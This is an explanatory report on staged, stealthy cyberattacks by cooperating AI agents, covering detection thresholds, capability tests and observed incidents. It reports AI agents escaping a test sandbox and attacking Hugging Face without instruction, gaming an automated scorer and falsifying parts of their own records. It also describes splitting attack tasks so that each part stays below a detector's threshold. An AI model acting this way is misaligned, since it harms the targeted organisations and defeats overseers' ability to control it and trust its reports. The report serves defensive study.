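# Staged, stealthy attacks by cooperating AI agents: how they work, how they are detected and how they can be prevented

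## Intrusions, AI agents and detectors

A staged, distributed attack by AI agents is a break-in to a computer system in which several AI programs divide the work. For example, one program lists the machines on a network, another logs in to a file server with a valid password, and a third obtains permission to send large files to an outside address. Administrators routinely do all of these things. The damage comes only once the programs together have all the access they need.

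Human intruders have worked in stages for decades, and security teams have built many of their tools around that pattern. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that groups of AI agents make it possible for smaller states and private groups to carry out sophisticated attacks that once required a well-funded government. The survey openly anticipates threats that the structure of such groups makes possible, including some that few people have yet seen in practice.

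### Breaking into a network

Most intrusions begin with a weakness. The entry for *vulnerability* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. A help desk that resets passwords for anyone who telephones therefore has a vulnerability, as does a web server with faulty code. An exploit takes advantage of the weakness. *Exploit*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, describes it as code, data or a sequence of commands that makes the target behave in unintended ways, typically so that the attacker can get in, gain higher access rights or run programs there.

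An intruder with a valid login may need no exploit at all. VITA's *Credential*, a glossary entry from Virginia's state IT agency, defines a credential roughly as information, such as a user ID and password, that establishes the access rights of a person or program. These rights are privileges, which permit access to something otherwise restricted, according to NIST's entry for *privilege*. Ordinary accounts have few privileges, so an intruder who starts with one often has to gain more, which is called privilege escalation. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, counts both full administrator rights and a user account that can reach one specific system as elevated access. An account with few privileges may therefore still have the one an intruder needs.

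Lateral movement means going from machine to machine inside the network. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that intruders may install their own remote-control tools for this or use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the system. It says the second method may be stealthier. With that method, the log contains a real user's name and a normal connection.

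Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, put such steps in order. The three worked at Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor, and they adapted the "kill chain" of military targeting doctrine to intrusions. Their chain has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and chooses targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
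2. Weaponization: the intruder packs an exploit and a remote-control program into one file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target. In the cases that Lockheed Martin's response team saw between 2004 and 2010, it came mostly by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or because a user opens the file.
5. Installation: the code leaves a backdoor, so that the intruder keeps a presence on the machine.
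6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that belongs to the intruder, who can now type commands on it.
7. Actions on objectives: only now does the intruder do what the intrusion was for. Usually that is copying data out, but it may be damaging data or using the machine as a stepping stone to the next one.

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that one successful countermeasure at any stage defeats an intrusion, because the intruder must complete every stage in the sequence. They illustrate this with three attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March, the intruders got past those defences by changing their packaging and delivery, but they reused the exploit. By June, the defenders had layered countermeasures from weaponization to command and control. At least one countermeasure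 had been in place for each of the three attempts.

The argument assumes that intruders reuse parts of their attacks, because defenders would learn little from an intruder who could easily rebuild every part for each attempt. It also assumes a single chain. If several agents try the same stage by different routes, blocking one route wastes one agent's work but doesn't stop the campaign. And an intruder who starts inside with a valid account skips most of the early stages, where Hutchins and colleagues most wanted defenders to act.

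MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, has no fixed order of attack stages. It sorts methods under 15 tactics, which are an attacker's reasons for acting, such as initial access, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection and exfiltration (carrying data out). Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under these tactics for company networks, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), and it adds an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An earlier change, recorded in MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), matters more for stealthy attacks. MITRE split its old "Defense Evasion" tactic into Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the security tools themselves, and Stealth, which covers hiding among normal behaviour. Cooperating agents that each do one small, ordinary task rely on Stealth, and can leave the security tools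 running without triggering alerts.

The human precedent is the advanced persistent threat, or APT. NIST's entry for *advanced persistent threat* describes an adversary with great expertise and resources that uses several means of attack, pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defenders' resistance. Its aims include stealing data and positioning itself to do harm later. Such an intruder's dwell time, the period from first entry to discovery, can therefore be long without any visible damage. Hutchins and colleagues contrasted these manually operated intrusions with viruses and worms, which spread by themselves and which antivirus software had greatly reduced. AI agents fit neither category, because they don't need a person at the keyboard but can change course when something fails.

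### Agents and how they cooperate

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent more briefly as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses again.

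*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a group of agents partly by its communication links, written as a set *C*. Under central direction every link joins the orchestrator to a worker:

$$C = \{(a_{\text{orch}}, a_i) : \forall i\}$$

A hybrid system adds some links between workers, and a decentralised one has no hierarchy. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them and combines the results. It also tracks progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop, according to *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems.

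In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent draws up a plan, starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own working memory, and then assembles their findings into an answer. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, but such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a chat. Early versions failed when the lead agent gave vague instructions, because subagents misread their tasks or repeated one another's searches. Each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. The subagents did not need one another's results and could not coordinate with one another. A subagent in such a system can do its task well without knowing the purpose of the task.

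Agents can also cooperate through a shared memory or workspace. The idea goes back to the "blackboard" programs of around 1980, in which separate problem-solvers worked together through a common store. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) proposes a version in which agents take tasks from a queue, see what their peers are working on, and add to or correct earlier findings.

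*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a machine can run, without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents wanted the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents relied on progress notes in the shared files. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. Progress stalled when the agents began working on the kernel, because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, until Carlini found a way to give each agent different files to test. The work of an intrusion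 can probably also be only partly divided among agents. They can search many machines at once, but an agent that needs a particular password to log in has to wait until another agent finds it.

For a defender, the two forms differ in where the plan can be found. An orchestrator's messages cover the whole operation, so an investigator who obtains them can reconstruct most of it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a central planner is also a single point of failure. Peers have no central planner, and they may never message one another, only read and change the same files. The investigator then has to find the workspace they share.

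### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each item of activity a score, *s(x)*, for how suspicious it is, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, τ. The item may be a login, a session or everything one account did in a day. Two numbers describe how well this works:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{attack items flagged}}{\text{all attack items}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

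Suppose a company logs 10,000 sessions in a day and 20 of them belong to an attack. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags 12 of the 20 and also 100 of the 9,980 harmless sessions. Recall is 60% and the false-positive rate about 1%. If the security team lowers the threshold to 0.5, the detector might flag 18 attack sessions and 998 harmless ones, for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. To improve both, the team needs a better score. (Even at the stricter setting, 100 of the 112 alarms are false, because attacks make up so small a share of all activity.)

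The choice of item, whether a session or a whole attack, matters as much as the threshold. If all 20 sessions belong to one attack, the detector misses eight of them at the stricter setting but still flags the attack, and an analyst who follows up any of the 12 alarms may find the rest. If the attackers instead divide the work into parts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ so small that each scores below τ, recall is zero for both the sessions and the attack, even though the detector is working as designed. A score computed on all the parts together might be high, but someone would first have to know which parts belong together.

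### Four conditions

The attack in question can now have a definition. An intrusion belongs to the type if it meets four conditions:

1. Several agents share the work, so that no single agent's record contains the whole.
2. The steps are staged: each prepares a later one.
3. The harmful act waits for assembled access, meaning a set of permissions, credentials and network paths, gathered separately, that together allow an act none of them allows alone.
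4. Each part looks ordinary by itself.

Assembled access is the combined access of several accounts, which can allow an action that no single account could perform. For example, one account may be able to read a customer database but have no connection to the outside, while another can send files out but cannot read the database. If both can open the same folder, agents that control the two accounts can export the customer records, even though neither account has more access than its job requires. The trigger condition is what must be true before the harmful step, which in this example is that the agents control both accounts and the folder.

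A part of an attack looks ordinary if a detector that scores it alone does not flag it at the threshold described in the previous section, one that is practical for the defender to run. The fourth condition therefore depends on the defender. The same attack may meet it at a company that only checks for failed logins, but not at one that compares each account with its own past behaviour. This makes such attacks awkward to count, but an absolute standard would be hard to apply because what is routine in one network is alarming in another.

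Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list eight dimensions along which attacks by groups of agents vary, and five of them bear on the definition. Locality describes whether an attack is visible in one agent, in several or across the whole network. When agents share the work of an attack, it becomes non-local, so checking each component on its own is not enough. Sharing the work also lowers attributability, the chance of tracing harm to a particular agent, coalition (a set of agents or accounts acting towards one goal) or cause. Attribution gets harder each time one agent delegates to another, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider it impossible where agents carry no traceable identifiers.

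Staging lengthens an attack's time horizon, which can range from a single moment to many sessions or a system's whole lifetime. Multi-step composition links the second condition to the fourth, because it covers attacks made up of actions that each fall below any single defence's threshold. Detectability ranges from floods of traffic that are obvious in aggregate to hidden messages that no statistical test can find, even with every communication in view. Attacks that meet the four conditions will often fall between these extremes, becoming visible only when someone correlates signals from across the system. An attack whose agents also hide their coordination well could be even harder to detect.

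None of the eight dimensions captures the third condition. A thief who takes a few files every week for a year and one who takes nothing until the last night have the same time horizon, but a defender can notice damage from the start with the first thief and only preparations until the last night with the second.

### Hard cases

The definition should exclude some things that resemble the attack, and five cases put pressure on it.

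| Case | Shared work | Staged | Waits for assembled access | Parts look ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of traffic from a botnet | Yes | Barely | No | Often |
| Self-spreading worm | No, each copy does everything | Yes | No | Seldom |
| One agent working alone for months | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Honest team of coding agents | Yes | Yes | No harmful act | Yes |
| Separate tasks, unintended harm | No common goal | No | No | Yes |

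CISA's *Explore Terms*, an online glossary, defines a botnet as a group of computers compromised by malicious code and controlled over a network. When the controller orders every machine to send requests to one website, the site may collapse even though each request looks normal. So the fourth condition can hold, and the machines share the work. But a flood requires volume and no permissions, the machines have nothing to assemble, and the attack is obvious as soon as it begins. This would still be true if AI agents replaced the machines. The attack would be different if the agents used their numbers to probe a target, pooled what each had learned and built a way in from the pieces. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also include this possibility under "swarm attacks".

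A worm copies itself from machine to machine, and each copy does the whole job of getting in, installing itself and spreading, so the copies don't divide the labour. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have a separate dimension for this, cascading, which covers whether a compromise travels beyond the point where it entered. Some worms lie dormant until a set date, which is a trigger condition of a sort, but they gain no access by waiting and could have done their damage on the first day.

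A single patient agent is harder to classify. It can move in stages, behave unremarkably and wait until it has everything it needs. With one account, it is an automated APT. If it has twelve accounts, a detector that scores accounts receives much the same records as it would from twelve agents with one account each. The number of agents is also partly a matter of convention, since Carlini's 16 agents were one model started afresh nearly 2,000 times. For detection, it is sensible to treat one agent with many accounts as a coalition. The distinction still matters for the response, because stopping the single agent ends the whole attack, whereas a real team of twelve can carry on after losing a member.

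Carlini's compiler project resembled a staged attack in that its agents shared the work, built on one another's results and did nothing remarkable individually. A software team may even hold back a release until every component and approval is in place, just as an attack can wait for a trigger condition. The only difference is that the system's owner wants the final action. Coordination is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and a monitor that flagged every group of coordinated agents would mostly flag ordinary work.

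Agents can also cause harm that nobody planned. Suppose one agent copies customer records to a test server to reproduce a bug, and another opens that server to the internet for a client demonstration. Both have followed their instructions, and the records are now public. Their actions together created the access, but no one was waiting to use it, so the case falls outside the definition. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat such cases under directness, the question of whether harm comes from an adversary's act or from the interaction alone. Their large-scale example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it, each by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

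The definition requires a goal, but the goal need not be a person's. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish intent specified by a human operator from intent that emerges in an agent's training, and they allow for mixtures. Agents that gathered access for a purpose their owner never gave them would meet all four conditions. An investigator might struggle to distinguish them from the two careless agents with the test server, since the logs could be identical until an agent downloads the records.

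## How well AI agents find vulnerabilities and carry out intrusions in tests

Agents need ordinary hacking skill to carry out a staged attack, and laboratories now measure that skill regularly. Researchers have tested whether agents can find unknown vulnerabilities, complete long intrusions and achieve more as a team than alone. Most of these tests measure whether agents succeed but not whether they set off security alerts, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent could stay hidden.

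### Finding unknown vulnerabilities

A zero-day is a previously unknown vulnerability, so a model that finds one can't have memorised it from its training data. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested Anthropic's model largely on zero-days in widely used open-source software. They gave each agent a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration. Another agent then checked whether any reported flaw was real and important.

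Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Anthropic had thousands more reports of flaws that the model rated high or critical. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. However, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by April, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest, so outsiders could check only a small share of them.

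Mythos Preview improved on earlier models much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels, compared with roughly 250 for each older model. It reached the top level, complete control of what the program does next, on ten targets, while the older models reached it on none.

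Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside research group's review of the public evidence, shows a similar split. The group combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Models' ability to find vulnerabilities was harder to assess, because existing benchmarks no longer separated the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the rise may reflect more searching, because Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

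Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support that doubt. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. These advantages would still help an intruder, because each failed attempt on a live system could set off an alert.

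Newer models have improved again. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's model on finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. In November, Anthropic reported another improvement in vulnerability discovery with Mythos 5.2, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

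High scores on older flaws may not carry over to newer ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known browser flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's technology blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

### Completing long intrusions

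An intruder usually has to do much more than exploit one flaw. Testers use cyber ranges to measure how well agents carry out longer attacks. These are simulated networks where an agent must find and complete a chain of steps without human help. The best-known ranges come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with access to the network.

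Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI reported in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later found that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

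Small errors add up over a long chain. If an agent completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain with probability

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish a 32-step task about 19% of the time. At 98.4%, it would finish about 60% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a failed step or find another route. But it helps explain how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that seldom finishes into one that usually does.

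AISI then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

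Twelve successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about the true success rate, but a model with a rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5.3 hours and cost about $50.

Constantin reported that the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This weakens the assumption behind the kill chain that intruders reuse parts of their attacks, because an agent that can rebuild its tools for a few hundred dollars has less reason to reuse old ones.

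Agents that succeed on one range don't succeed on every network. On CyScenarioBench, which also requires a complete attack, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 for the same benchmark.

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, while the public gets a more restricted system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards offer much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users can then remove the safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched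 Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the older ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and it found that this gap had broadly held.

### Working as a team

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provided early evidence that models could gain from working together. The researchers paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not, and tested whether the pair would produce deliberately vulnerable code. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 3%. The weaker model lacked the skill and the stronger one refused the full task. The combination succeeded by getting round that refusal, so the result doesn't show that two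 models have more hacking skill than one.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, came closer to measuring teamwork. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system and report its weaknesses. They recruited ten professionals to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional had a student-level account and could actively work for up to ten hours. The AI agents worked from the same kind of machine as the professionals, and most received the same instructions.

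The researchers' own agent program, ARTEMIS, has an orchestrator that starts sub-agents for particular tasks and a module that checks their findings. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.82 on average. Lin and colleagues scored every participant on how difficult and serious the reported vulnerabilities were. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only the first ten hours.

| Agent program | Model | Starts sub-agents | Valid reports | Score | Professionals outscored |
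|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mix from three companies | Yes | 82% | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | Yes | 55% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | No | 57% | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 57% | 23.6 | None |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | No | 80% | 19.4 | None |

The best professional scored 111.4. The three programs that used GPT-5 offer the most useful comparison for teamwork, because the model stays the same. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS scored higher than the GPT-5 version, but Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the models.

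Using multiple agents can explain only part of ARTEMIS's lead. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept notes, summarised its progress and started fresh sessions so that it could work all day. A single agent with the same memory and ability to keep working might have closed much of the gap. Two other multi-agent programs found nothing. Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance because its plan was too rigid, and MAPTA refused the task. On Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

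Their observations do show that dividing the work helped ARTEMIS follow up leads. When a scan turned up something promising, ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent to investigate and carried on scanning, whereas one of the better professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS also moved on too soon. On one system it reported a minor flaw and missed a far more serious one that 80% of the professionals found, partly because it struggled with graphical interfaces. The strongest professionals were more likely to use a first foothold to get further in, which matters more to an intruder than finding many flaws.

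In a follow-up test, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore knowing what to look for, and a teammate that shared what it had learned could plausibly help. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, while the mixed version cost $59, roughly as much as a professional.

In the Mythos Preview search, Carlini and colleagues divided the work even more simply. They gave each agent a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. Otherwise, many agents might have found the same bug, just as the agents in Carlini's compiler project all tried to fix the same one. Extra agents may help less with the later steps of an intrusion, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

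None of these tests compared a team with a single agent given the same model, running time and budget. Lin and colleagues leave tests of different agent designs to future work. AISI places a single agent on the network in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and Mythos Preview completed both that way. An attacker with a strong model may therefore have little need for the added skill of a team. Better reasons to use a team may be speed, wider coverage and, for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, the chance to spread traces over many accounts.

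### Skill and stealth

AISI's earlier ranges provide little evidence about that last advantage because they had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI acknowledged these limits in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The discussion under dgavey's Hacker News post, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, quotes more detail from AISI's paper on the ranges. The testers had installed security software but had not set it to block attacks. They counted the alerts but left them out of the scores, although they recognised that a model that gets further while setting off many alerts may be less of a threat than a quieter one.

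Zero Energy is a stronger test of skill because its network is better protected. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median run time of 15 hours, but these results don't show how many alerts it caused or whether a security team would have had time to act.

Lin and colleagues ran their test on a real network with real monitoring, but the university's IT staff knew about it and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Ordinary defences therefore detected some of the activity. ARTEMIS placed second with this permission, and an intruder without it might have lost access long before the ten hours ended.

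Static hacking puzzles also don't measure how an AI would behave against an automated defender. Advanced models succeed on these puzzles more than 75% of the time, according to *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a blog post from Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools. The company favours ranges in which an attacking AI and a defending AI work at the same time, though it has a commercial interest in that view.

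Irregular tests evasion, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research in a set of short challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. That total covers all three areas, and one success in several tries is a lenient standard for stealth, because an intruder on a live network may not get a second try after an alert.

A long chain of steps also helps the defender, because each step is another chance to detect the attack. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that someone acts on. If those chances are independent, an agent that never fails a step still finishes unnoticed only about 19% of the time. A useful test of stealth would therefore use a network where a response can end the run, and count the runs that reach the goal before anyone responds.

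## Attacks with teams of AI agents observed so far

Real intrusions provide some of the evidence about stealth that the tests lack, because the network's owners can respond. Between November 2025 and November 2026, AI companies, security firms, a victim and a government agency described eight cases, or groups of cases, in which attackers used, or probably used, AI agents. None clearly meets all four conditions of the definition. The agents usually shared the work and moved in stages, but they tended to use new access as soon as they got it.

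### An espionage campaign in small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains the earliest detailed account of such an attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

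The attackers' software used Claude as an orchestrator to break each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and hand them to Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agent received it without the malicious context. The attackers also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. The software tracked each attack's progress and combined results across sessions, so anyone reading a single session would have seen only part of the plan.

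Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

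Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second, far faster than a person could type. Claude had treated single tasks as routine, but Anthropic noticed the unusual pace and volume of all the tasks together. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, which suggests that the first alert exposed only part of it. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, not whether the same activity looked ordinary inside the victims' networks.

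### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest known team of attacking agents had no criminal or spy behind it. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, gives the victim's account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. An intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a server that processes uploads. The intruder gained higher privileges, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers managed together) over a weekend.

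Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with its public models. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and correlating several signals exposed the break-in. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

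Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. After breaking out of it, they attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the agents worked together. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

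Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

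The dates below come from METR's investigation and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents in training discover notes that other agents have left in a shared store of software packages, and start using it as a message board |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning. Staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
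| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds the compromise and takes the store offline |
| July 8 | With testing under way again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Agents have administrative access in several clusters |
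| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

One agent posted the user credentials, which others could then use. Later, an agent recovered a credential for Hugging Face's internal systems, and a separate run took it from the board and used it to get one for cloud storage. Sharing credentials gave the agents far more access than any of them had gained alone, and they used that access before they had collected all the credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access in several clusters. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

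The agents combined the two forms of cooperation described earlier. Any agent that found the board could use it as a shared workspace, but coordinators soon emerged. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. A large share of the runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that METR identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, which METR attributes partly to these runs ending and partly to the lack of useful results.

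The incident also provides some evidence that a team can do more than a single agent, a question the laboratory tests left open. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which a lone agent could not have done. METR judges that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. The incident was not a controlled comparison, and the agents never found a general way to cheat the scorer in the period METR studied.

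Explaining the attack required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which linked the two companies' evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response, and it had noticed some of the agents' activity in May and June.

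METR's figures are less certain than their precision suggests. The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, a small fraction of the agents' communication was missing, and the agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw only small tests of this kind but could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

### Criminal campaigns in autumn 2026

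The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports Google's finding that a financially motivated group used several AI agents to steal thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built the agent system from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator. Their outgoing traffic came from the victim's own network addresses, so it looked legitimate.

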